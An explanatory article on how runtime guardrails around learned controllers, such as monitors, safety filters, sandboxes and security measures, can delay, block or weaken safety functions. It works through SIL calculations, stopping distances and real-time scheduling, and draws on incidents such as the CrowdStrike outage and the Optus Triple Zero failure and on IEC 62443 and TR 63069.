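# Runtime guardrails on learned controllers and their effect on safety functions

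## What is a runtime guardrail, and how could it harm a safety function?

A runtime guardrail is a component that engineers add to a working control system to check, limit, replace or contain what a learned controller does. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from the hand-written control laws of older controllers. One example is a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles. Another is a robot policy that turns images and a verbal instruction into arm movements, a type that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey in *Physical AI*.

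Engineers add guardrails because they can rarely prove that a learned controller is safe. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the complexity and changeability of neural networks. It is usually easier to prove something about a small component around the network, since that component has no performance goals to meet, and the proof still holds after someone retrains the network. But the guardrail then shares a control loop with the equipment's existing protections and, like anything else in the loop, can stop it from working properly.

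### Safety functions and how often they may fail

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazard arises. The term belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems that must respond correctly to what their sensors measure. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved.

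IEC (2004), in its introductory guide to the standard, uses an electric motor as an example. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

The guide's longer example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the machine must cut power to the motor and apply a brake so that the blade stops within 1 second. The safety function is this whole requirement, including the time limit, so a brake that stops the blade after 1.3 seconds has failed even if every part works as its maker intended.

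A safety function also includes everything needed to carry it out, from the sensor through the control logic and communication links to the final actuator. A guardrail anywhere on that path is therefore part of the safety function, regardless of how the drawings label it. In some machines, the controller is also part of the safety function. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that where safety depends on control functions that run continuously, as in much machinery and railway signalling, functional safety also covers those control functions.

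IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For functions that operate often or all the time, each level limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to do its job. The software company itemis lists the band for each level as follows. The right-hand column converts each band's upper limit into years of uninterrupted operation.

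| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit equals one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

The blade brake has to meet SIL 2. Nobody may claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single complex system, because the IEC considers that the lowest rate such systems can currently achieve. For functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the standard instead uses the average probability that the function fails when needed.

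In a manual, the equipment maker Schneider Electric tells users to add up the hourly failure rates of all the components in a safety function and compare the total with the limit. Suppose a sensor, its logic and a brake have a combined dangerous failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which satisfies SIL 2. If every brake command must then pass through a guardrail that wrongly blocks commands at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the function drops to SIL 1.

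These numbers cover only random hardware failures, which is an important limitation for learned controllers. A specification mistake or software bug has no meaningful hourly rate, as itemis notes, so the standard handles such faults through requirements on how people develop the system. A software guardrail can therefore contain a fault that disables the brake without changing these numbers.

### Safety and security

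As used here, safety concerns harm from faults and from insufficient performance, while security concerns harm from deliberate interference. If a car fails to brake for a lorry and hits it, the cause could be any of these. A corroded connector may have cut the signal, which is a fault. Every part may have worked as built, but the network did not recognise the dark lorry because it saw too few like it in training, which is insufficient performance. Both of these are safety matters. The collision is a security matter if an intruder sent a forged message that cancelled the braking.

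Engineers reasonably treat safety and security separately, because a limit in failures per hour suits faults with measurable rates, such as connector corrosion, but is of little use for attacks. An intruder chooses when to attack and can repeat an attack for as long as it works. IEC therefore left precautions against unauthorised persons outside the scope of IEC 61508. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, brings security into the hazard and risk analysis. It sets no further requirements on malevolent action and refers readers to separate security standards. Voting on the draft closes on 13 November 2026. Safety engineers and security engineers thus often work from different documents on the same cable, and someone still has to check whether the security measures follow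 the general rule that security must not impair safety.

### Four kinds of guardrail

The simplest kind of guardrail is the runtime monitor, which observes the running system and raises an alarm when a condition no longer holds, for instance when the distance to the car ahead falls below a set value. The alarm changes the system's behavior only through the response engineers connect to it, and that response can also cause harm. It might be a shutdown or a switch to a fallback controller, which is a simpler and more trusted controller that takes over from the learned one.

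A safety filter acts on the command itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a mapping from the system's present state, x, and the input that the main controller wants, u_des, to the input that the equipment receives, u_act. The filter must keep the system safe and, within that limit, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. Most of the time the two inputs are identical.

The tutorial distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule right now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. A safety filter therefore has to intervene while the car can still stop, which means altering or replacing commands that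 look harmless when they arrive.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the memory, processor time, devices and messages a program can use, without checking what the program's commands mean. If a learned controller crashes, or an intruder gains control of it, the sandbox keeps the damage from reaching, for example, the braking software's memory.

The fourth kind is the security measure, a technical or procedural defence against deliberate interference. Authentication checks that a message comes from its stated source, scanning searches files or traffic for known malicious content, and traffic filtering drops messages that match no permitted pattern. These checks concern the origin and form of a message, so a genuine, correctly signed command would pass all of them even if carrying it out would cause a collision.

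### Four ways to do harm

A guardrail harms a safety function only if the function performs worse with the guardrail than without it. This excludes the most common complaint about monitors, the missed detection, because a monitor that fails to signal a danger leaves the equipment about as exposed as it would be without the monitor. A false alarm can do harm because it can trigger a false intervention, which is an override or shutdown when the original command was safe.

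A guardrail can block a command that the safety function needs. A traffic filter may drop an emergency-stop message because a software update changed its format, or a sandbox may block the controller's access to the device that operates the brake. In either case, the safety function fails even if every other part of the chain works.

A guardrail can also delay the command. Every check takes time, and a sandbox that limits processor time may slow the controller when a crowded scene demands the most computation. Gao and colleagues describe how a robot's body and surroundings keep moving while it senses and computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the arm reaches for it. A guardrail adds to that delay. In the blade machine, a check that takes 0.2 seconds would use a fifth of the time allowed.

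A guardrail can replace the command with a worse one. This is a particular risk with filters and fallback controllers, because they produce commands of their own. Hobbs and colleagues use the word innocuity for the property that a component has no unacceptable effect on the larger system. Their example is Auto GCAS, a system that automatically pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive towards the ground. Its designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. For example, the manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, and a failed navigation unit must not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

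Finally, a guardrail can fail together with the thing it protects. In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack defeats two layers that engineers counted as independent. For example, low sun that blinds the learned controller's camera also blinds a monitor using the same camera, and two programs on one processor both stop when its power supply fails. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose two layers each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If one in ten of each layer's failures has a cause that the layers share, both fail on roughly 1 in 900.

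Even 1 in 900 is better than the 1 in 100 of a single layer, so the guardrail still helps in this case. It can cause harm indirectly if someone relies on the 1 in 10,000 figure and leaves out another protection or lets the machine run faster. It can also cause harm directly if it is the shared cause of failure, for instance if it crashes the processor on which the safety function also runs.

### A car, an obstacle and 0.2 seconds

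Delay is the easiest of these harms to calculate. A car travels at 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h, and can brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and t the delay between the moment the car needs the brake command and the moment braking begins. With no delay the first term vanishes and the car needs 400 / 16 = 25 m. A guardrail that adds 0.2 s adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 m, for a total of 29 m.

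If an obstacle is 27 m ahead, the car without the guardrail stops 2 m short of it. With the guardrail, the car travels 4 m before the brakes act. It then has 23 m left but needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s, or 20 km/h. No component has failed, and the guardrail has approved the right command. The car began inside the safe set described earlier, and the delay from the check took it outside.

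The spare 2 m amount to 0.1 s at this speed, so the car will collide if the guardrail adds more than 0.1 s and will still stop in time if it adds less. A designer who knows about a 0.2 s delay can allow for it by lowering the speed. At 19.2 m/s, 4 per cent slower, the car stops within 27 m with the guardrail in place. The delay is dangerous when nobody included it in the calculation, or when it is usually 0.02 s but occasionally 0.2 s.

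The other harms can occur in the same scene. If the guardrail blocks the brake command, the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. If a filter replaces full braking with a gentler 6 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, the car needs 33 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s. If the controller and its monitor both rely on one camera and glare blinds that camera, neither commands braking.

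This is a simplification. Real brakes take time to build up force, wet roads reduce deceleration, and the learned controller needs computing time. Each of these lengthens the stopping distance with or without the guardrail, leaving less room for any delay the guardrail adds. The car industry also grades safety functions on its own scale, which is related to SILs, so the hourly limits above apply to the car only by analogy.

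### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep going

Whether a false intervention does harm depends heavily on what the equipment can fall back to. A parked vehicle or a closed valve will usually stay safe with nobody in control. Hobbs and colleagues say that ground vehicles, and aircraft that take off and land vertically, can bring themselves to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its nearest equivalent is a circle it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. For a spacecraft, the equivalent is a safe orbit. In a note to its definition of a safe state, IEC recognizes that some safe states exist only as long as something continuously controls the equipment, for a short time or indefinitely.

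In the IEC definition that Schneider Electric reproduces, a "safe failure" includes one that makes a safety function operate when it isn't needed, and so puts the equipment into a safe state. That fits the blade machine, where the blade stops and the operator restarts it. A guardrail that shuts down an aircraft's flight controller for no reason has also tripped unnecessarily, but the aircraft isn't in a safe state unless another controller is already working.

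Cars belong to both groups at different times. A car stopped in a parking bay is in a safe state, but one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night is in serious danger. A guardrail that treats standstill as safe everywhere will therefore sometimes create a hazard by stopping the car.

The right balance between missed detections and false alarms depends on the consequences of a false alarm. For a lift door, Hobbs and colleagues would accept many false alarms to detect almost everyone in the doorway, because a passenger whose lift won't move can nearly always take the stairs. Auto GCAS has to keep false alarms very rare, because each one takes control of the aircraft from its pilot in flight.

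## How have security measures stopped or delayed safety functions in practice?

The documented cases come from hospitals, factories, a gas utility and a telephone network. None involved a learned controller, and several involved a screen or telephone service that people depend on in an emergency rather than a safety function in the IEC's sense. They are still useful evidence because their causes were ordinary, such as a virus scan on a shared computer or a badly tested update, and could disable the safety functions around a learned controller in the same way.

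### Scans that interrupt equipment

On 8 February 2016, the screen showing a patient's readings went black during a heart catheterisation at a US hospital. The readings came from Merge Hemo, a system in which a module connected to the patient sends data to a PC that displays and logs them. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* quotes the adverse event report held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The PC had lost contact with the rest of the system, and antivirus software turned out to be scanning it every hour. Staff kept the patient sedated for about five minutes while they restarted the application, then completed the procedure.

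According to the report, the hospital had ignored the installation instructions, which told customers to scan only vulnerable files and to skip medical images and patient data. IBTimes UK presents this as the FDA's conclusion, but the manufacturer may have written the report. The phrase "our experience has shown" sounds like the manufacturer, and manufacturers do file such reports with the FDA. If the manufacturer did write it, it had an interest in blaming the hospital.

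A later recall is another reason for caution about blaming the anti-malware scan. Seven weeks after the incident, the manufacturer began recalling Merge Hemo because the monitor sometimes failed to communicate with its PC at power-up. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017) gives the cause as software design and includes version 9.40.1, the version named in The HIPAA Journal's account of the incident, *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*. The recall concerns a fault at power-up, whereas the incident happened mid-procedure, and the FDA draws no link between the two. The scan is still the most likely explanation, but the quoted passages don't explain how it broke the connection. It may have used up the processor's time or locked a file that the application needed.

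Antivirus software can also destroy data. In April 2016 the same manufacturer recalled all versions of two systems for storing eye images because an antivirus scan could misidentify a newly captured image as an unwanted file and permanently delete it, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017).

Network scans can be even more dangerous, because they can make connected equipment move. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes three incidents, two of which began with a ping sweep. A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. During one sweep, a 9-foot robot arm whose controller was on standby swung around 180 degrees. The only person in the room happened to be out of its reach. In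 a chip factory, a sweep meant only to take an inventory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

The third incident happened during a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. A gas utility had ordered the test for its office network, but the testers strayed into a part of it connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

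Duggan gives no dates, company names or technical diagnosis for any of these three incidents, so they show that such accidents happen but not how often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology repeats all three in SP 800-82, its guide to industrial control security, so those accounts are not additional cases. Duggan's report also gives general reasons why industrial equipment is fragile. Its processors are often generations old and easy to overload, and its networks are slow. Its communication software may also contain errors that cause problems only when a scanner sends it something it would never receive in normal operation.

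The report recommends collecting the same information without sending anything. An engineer can read the address tables in the network switches, listen passively to traffic, follow the cables by hand, or run the scan on a duplicate system. If active testing goes ahead, Duggan wants people on site who can run the process manually.

### Updates and upgrades that cut off a service

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The update crashed computers in hospitals and many other places. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon receives frequent files of matching rules, which a component called the Content Interpreter compares with activity on the computer. The fault arose because a new type of rule, added in February 2024, had 21 input fields, but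 the code that fed the interpreter supplied only 20 values.

This caused no problems for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the interpreter never read that field. All 12 of the company's automated test cases had a wildcard there too. On 19 July, one of the new rules required a specific value. When the interpreter tried to read the missing 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed the whole machine.

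CrowdStrike had a guardrail against bad rules, a program called the Content Validator that checked each file before release. It passed the faulty file because it used the same incorrect definition as the rules, which gave 21 fields. This is a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. Comparing the rules with what the interpreter actually received would have revealed the mistake.

Two design choices turned a small bug into a large outage. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block more than an ordinary program can. An error there crashes the whole computer, including software unrelated to security. The company also sent the update to all customers at once. It has since added a check on the number of fields, tests with specific values, and staged releases that send each new rule to a few machines before the rest.

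Staff could not repair the crashed machines over the internet and had to visit them one by one. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that procedures had been delayed, diverted and cancelled, and that some local emergency call centres were down.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the outage's effect on hospitals from outside their networks. They were already probing hospitals' public internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they looked for hospitals where far fewer addresses responded than in the previous two weeks. They also queried the interfaces through which hospitals exchange patient records. The sample included only US hospitals that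 use Epic's records software.

Researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the services, such as donation pages and test systems, had no clear connection to patient care. In the address scans, 58 per cent of the disruptions ended within 6 hours and about 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours.

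Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) quotes a CrowdStrike statement calling the analysis "junk science". CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed, or were really down. This objection is fair for any single hospital in the sample but much weaker for the total. The record interfaces had averaged 6 outages a day in the two weeks before the update and had 128 on the day itself, so only around 1 in 20 of those would have been expected anyway. A bigger limitation is that the study counts services that did not answer, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed or how many hospitals managed with paper records.

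A more recent case affected people in danger more directly. On 18 September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall, a device that filters traffic between networks. It had planned the work weeks ahead and rated it low risk. Kerry Schott's independent review, summarised in TelSoc's *News and Events*, found that staff isolated the firewall without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls still went through by other routes, but most calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed, so testing the network with an ordinary call would not have revealed the fault.

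As a fallback, a phone that cannot make an emergency call through its own network is supposed to "camp on" to a competitor's. This also failed for many callers, which Schott called "most troubling". James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that the outage lasted almost 14 hours and that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect. The review found at least 10 mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia.

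The number of deaths remains unsettled. James reports two linked deaths, Chisholm, speaking for the government in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, told the Australian Senate of three, and iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* gives four. Linking a death to the outage also does not prove that a connected call would have saved the person. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

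The calls failed because of maintenance on the firewall, not its filtering, and a safety analysis can easily miss this kind of harm if it considers only how a security measure behaves in normal use. iTnews also reports that an Optus outage in November 2023 began when a safety preset in the company's routers triggered. That outage blocked emergency calls too, so a protective limit and a security upgrade each disabled the same service within two years. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* reports that in September 2026 a Senate inquiry called for mandatory roaming between Australian mobile networks. Roaming would give callers a second route when their own network is unavailable, but the failed camp-on suggests that this route will need testing with real phones and real emergency calls.

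### What carries over to learned controllers

The CrowdStrike case comes closest to involving machine learning, because Falcon uses learned models to detect attacks. But the faulty rules were hand-written, and the company describes them as separate from those models. So there is no direct evidence here of a security measure disabling the safety functions around a neural network.

A security program in the kernel of a robot's computer can crash the robot's braking software as easily as it crashed hospital PCs, whether a neural network or a hand-written program controls the robot. The consequences may well be worse. The hospital team had five minutes to restart a monitor because the patient was sedated and people controlled the procedure, but a delivery robot crossing a road has no such pause unless another controller is ready to take over.

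Learned controllers also tend to need a lot of computing power, which leaves less for scans and other checks. Engineers can calculate in advance whether a particular scan will make a safety function late.

### How a 3 ms scan breaks a 10 ms deadline

Many control computers use fixed-priority scheduling. Each task has a permanent rank, and the processor always runs the highest-ranked task that has work to do, interrupting any lower one. The response time of a task is the longest it can take to finish, counted from the moment it becomes ready. A standard equation, which Joseph and Pandya published in 1986, gives it as

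R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

Here C is the longest processor time the task needs. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which starts at intervals of Tⱼ and uses Cⱼ of processor time each time. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can interrupt. Because R appears on both sides, one starts with R = C, calculates the right-hand side, substitutes the result for R, and repeats until R stops changing.

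Take a computer with two tasks. A control task needs 2 ms every 5 ms and has the highest priority. A safety task, which decides whether to brake, needs 4 ms every 10 ms and must finish before its next start. For the safety task the steps are:

- 4 + ⌈4/5⌉ · 2 = 6
- 4 + ⌈6/5⌉ · 2 = 8
- 4 + ⌈8/5⌉ · 2 = 8

So it always finishes within 8 ms, with 2 ms to spare. Now someone adds a security scan that needs 3 ms every 50 ms and ranks it between the two:

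- 4 + 1 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 9
- 4 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 11
- 4 + 3 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 13
- 4 + 3 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 13

With the 3 ms scan, the safety task can take 13 ms, which is 5 ms longer than before and 3 ms past its deadline. The delay is longer than the scan itself because the extra wait gives the control task time to interrupt once more. The three tasks together use 86 per cent of the processor's capacity (40 + 40 + 6), so a designer who looked only at average load would see no problem.

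At the lowest priority, the scan has to wait for the other tasks. Successive iterations of the calculation raise its response time from 3 to 9, 11, 17 and finally 19 ms, well within its 50 ms interval, and the safety task's response time stays at 8 ms. A third option is to keep the scan at a higher priority than the safety task but split it into 1 ms pieces, with one piece run every 10 ms. The safety task's response time is then 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 ms. The table below gives worst-case response times for all four arrangements.

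| Arrangement | Safety task (deadline 10 ms) | Complete scan |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 8 ms | none |
| Scan above the safety task | 13 ms | 5 ms |
| Scan at lowest priority | 8 ms | 19 ms |
| Scan in 1 ms pieces above the safety task | 9 ms | 23 ms |

Testing can miss the problem. Suppose the control and safety tasks start together every 10 ms and leave the processor idle from 8 to 10 ms into each cycle. A scan causes no missed deadlines if it starts between 8 and 9 ms into the cycle, but starting at any other point makes one run of the safety task late. Because the scans are 50 ms apart, a multiple of 10, they all start at the same point in the cycle. A tester might therefore see no missed deadlines in thousands of scans, until a restart shifts the starting point and every scan causes one.

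A delay of 3 ms may not matter much physically, since the car in the earlier example travels only 6 cm in that time. But some controllers have a watchdog, a timer that shuts the system down when a task misses its deadline, and on those controllers the late run causes a false intervention. Longer scans are dangerous even without a watchdog. If the scan took 100 ms in the same middle position, the equation would give 174 ms for the safety task, an increase of 166 ms, which is more than the 0.1 s that the car could spare.

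The equation assumes one processor, tasks that do not wait for each other's data, and a known upper limit on each task's processor time. The upper limit is the hardest condition to meet for a learned controller that takes longer to process a crowded scene. If the control task sometimes needs 3 ms instead of 2, the safety task takes exactly 10 ms to finish instead of 8, even without a scan.

### Security checks in spare processor time

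In *Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems* (2016), Hasan, Mohan and colleagues show how to add security tasks to a legacy control system without changing its existing tasks. The security tasks run at the lowest priority, so they use only the time that the control and safety tasks leave over. The designer sets an ideal and a maximum interval between runs of each security task, and an optimisation then looks for intervals as close to the ideal as the spare time allows.

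They judge the result by the ratio of the ideal interval to the achieved one. In the example above, suppose the designer wants to run the 3 ms scan every 10 ms. That would take 30 per cent of the processor, but only 20 per cent is free. At lowest priority, the scan can take up to 19 ms to finish, so 19 ms is the shortest interval that guarantees each run ends before the next begins. The ratio is therefore 10/19, or about 0.53.

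Security checks that run only in spare processor time detect intrusions more slowly, and the delay grows steeply as the processor gets busier. Suppose a complete check of the system's files needs 5 seconds of processor time. It takes 25 seconds when 20 per cent of the processor is free, and 100 seconds when 5 per cent is free. In the 100-second case, an intruder who needs 30 seconds to alter a file, use it and restore the original could finish before the check reaches that file. Splitting a scan into pieces has a similar weakness, because the intruder can move malicious code from a part not yet scanned to one already scanned.

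*Contego* (2017), by the same group, partly addresses this with two modes. In passive mode, security tasks run in spare time as before. When something suspicious happens, the system switches to active mode, where security tasks may take priority over some control tasks, but only if the timing analysis shows that every deadline will still be met. The gain therefore depends on how much slack the control tasks already had. In the two-task example, the safety task has 2 ms of slack, so a security task of up to 2 ms could take priority over it, but the 3 ms scan could not.

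Giving the scan low priority also means that an attacker who has taken over a higher-priority task can keep the processor busy so that the scan never runs. A sandbox that limits that task's processor time would prevent this, but the limit must still cover the task's legitimate needs.

### The delay from authenticating messages

Authentication adds delay on the network as well as in the processor. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. The sender usually includes a counter with the code, so that an intruder cannot record a valid message and resend it later.

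The extra length matters in cars because many still use the Controller Area Network (CAN), whose classic messages carry at most 8 bytes of data. A common scheme from AUTOSAR, the car industry's software partnership, adds 4 bytes, a 24-bit code and 8 bits of the counter. On a network running at 500,000 bits per second, a message with 4 bytes of data takes at most 190 microseconds, or 270 with authentication. If the data already fill all 8 bytes, these 4 bytes must go in a second message, which raises the total from 270 to 460 microseconds. The car in the example moves about 4 mm in the extra 190 microseconds, so this delay alone will not cause a collision.

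The effect on the rest of the network can be larger. If every message on the network carries 4 bytes and gains 4 more, traffic increases by 42 per cent, and a network that was 60 per cent busy becomes 85 per cent busy. CAN sends messages in order of fixed priority, so low-priority messages wait longer as traffic grows, for much the same reason that the safety task did. A low-priority wheel-speed reading might reach the brake controller late, even if a top-priority brake message is hardly delayed.

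In an electrical substation, when a protective device detects a short circuit, its message to open a circuit breaker may have to arrive within 3 ms. IEC 62351-6, a security standard for these networks, at first prescribed RSA signatures, which take far more computation than codes based on a shared key. Hohlbaum, Braendle and Alvarez, engineers at the equipment maker ABB, concluded in *Cyber Security Practical Considerations for Implementing IEC 62351* (2010) that the processors in such devices could not handle the signatures in time. The 2020 edition of the standard switched to shared-key codes, which are much faster but require every device to hold the secret key.

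Authentication can also block a message entirely. If a brake unit restarts and loses its message count, it will reject genuine commands as replays of old ones until its count is synchronized with the sender's again. A test that measures only the delay of accepted messages will not detect these rejections.

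## What do standards require so that security measures leave safety functions intact?

Safety equipment needs security measures, even though scans, filters and updates can disable safety functions. An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 shows why. The plant had a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Intruders reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they loaded malicious software, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' logic.

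The controllers ran their program on redundant processors and checked that the copies matched. According to FireEye, the security company that investigated, a failed check made the controllers shut the plant down, and the owner discovered the intrusion while looking for the cause. FireEye judged that the intruders had not meant to stop the plant and were probably still developing a way to damage it. The controllers also had a key switch that prevents reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows it.

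Reliability calculations often assume that a safety function's failures are unrelated to the need for it, and an attack like this breaks that assumption. If a shutdown function is out of order for 1 hour in every 1,000 and the plant needs it once a year, then under this assumption it will be out of order when needed about once in 1,000 years. But an intruder with access to both the ordinary controls and the safety system can disable the shutdown function and then raise the pressure.

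Safety equipment therefore needs security measures, and the people who write standards have to prevent those measures from disabling it.

### The essential-functions rule in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Its central safeguard against the side effects of security measures protects essential functions. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) reproduces the definition of an essential function as one required to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. This includes safety functions, ordinary control, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. Engineers call the loss of these loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view, respectively. The black screen during the heart catheterisation was a loss of view.

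Part 3-3 of the series, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), contains the requirements for whole control systems. According to a synopsis of the Indian edition, BIS's *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, but office IT security measures, as often deployed, do have this potential. The plant owner therefore has to decide which functions are essential. Engineering support may not be, in which case a security action may interrupt it temporarily.

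One clause of part 3-3, on support of essential functions, turns the principle into specific limits.

| Security mechanism | Limit |
|---|---|
| Account lockout | Accounts that an essential function needs must not lock, even briefly |
| Identity and permission checks | They must not prevent a safety function from starting |
| Records of operators' actions | Recording must not add significant delay |
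| Certificate authority, which issues digital identities | In high-availability systems, its failure must not interrupt essential functions |
| Isolation of a network zone | Essential functions must continue while the zone is cut off |
| Protection against message floods | A flood must not prevent a safety function from acting |

A simple calculation supports the limit on certificate authorities. To meet SIL 3, a safety function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Suppose every shutdown command needs approval from an identity server that works 99.9 per cent of the time and is down for about 9 hours a year. The server alone would block 1 shutdown in 1,000, so the function could not reach SIL 3 even if every other part were perfect.

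The limit on isolation affects where engineers can put equipment. Under IEC 62443, a plant is divided into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, connected by controlled links called conduits. A zone can lose its connection if the device guarding its boundary fails and blocks all traffic, or if operators cut the zone off during an attack. A safety function with its pressure sensor in one zone and its valve in another would then stop working, unless loss of the signal triggers a shutdown. Similarly, if a robot's learned controller runs on a remote server, the fallback controller and the sensors it needs have to be on the robot's side of the boundary.

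Part 3-3 also requires systems to be able to put their outputs into a predetermined state when an attack makes normal operation impossible. The outputs might be switched off, held at the last good value, or set to a fixed value. Documentation for the industrial control platform PLCnext calls this "fail-secure" and gives its purpose as limiting further risks to health, safety and the environment. A safety engineer needs to choose the state, because holding the last value may suit an oven for a minute, but a car that holds its last steering angle at the end of a bend will leave the road.

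After a risk assessment, an owner may accept a security measure that halts production, but not one that causes a loss of protection with consequences for people or the environment. Ranking protection above production in this way works only for equipment that is safe once it stops, unlike an aircraft in flight.

In February 2026 the European standards body CENELEC proposed an amendment to part 4-2, which sets the rules for individual components, to align it with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) requires a component intended for use in a larger system to respect that system's essential-function limits. Its guidance on authentication between devices adds that authentication must not prevent local emergency actions. However, the acceptance criteria for the authentication requirement cover only whether devices identify and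 authenticate each other. An evaluator who tested nothing else could pass a component that rejects a genuine emergency stop.

CENELEC grades security in four levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. At the two highest levels, components must require at least two proofs of identity from human users, such as a password and a one-time code. An operator in an emergency may not have time to provide both. The draft therefore allows an authorised user to disable login where physical access is controlled, but security then depends partly on the lock on the control room door.

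### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

IEC TR 63069, published in May 2019, is IEC's guide to applying IEC 62443, which covers security, together with IEC 61508, which covers safety. As a technical report, it contains recommendations but no requirements.

IEC separates the safety domain (the work done under IEC 61508 and its results) from the security domain (the equivalent under IEC 62443). The security environment links the two domains. IEC defines it as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers create and maintain this environment around the safety system. Safety engineers then design and assess the safety functions inside it.

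The report has three guiding principles. Hunter (2019) explains them in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* using a railway interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. Hunter belonged to the working group that produced the report, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

- **Protection of safety implementations.** Security measures should keep threats from affecting safety functions, for example by allowing only authorised people and devices to reach the interlocking.
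- **Protection of security implementations.** Safety features should not open a way around security. An intruder could use an emergency key or password to get into the interlocking, and an operator who delays security patches to keep the system stable leaves known weaknesses open.
- **Compatibility of implementations.** Security measures should not impair safety functions. A patch to security software could produce false detections that block the interlocking, an expired certificate could lock staff out during an emergency, and a penetration test on the live system could set off or block its functions.

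Hunter's examples of incompatibility closely resemble the incidents at hospitals, the gas utility and Optus, so the working group had recognised the problem by 2019. Its critics object to how the group proposed to handle the problem.

### Can engineers assess safety on the assumption that security works?

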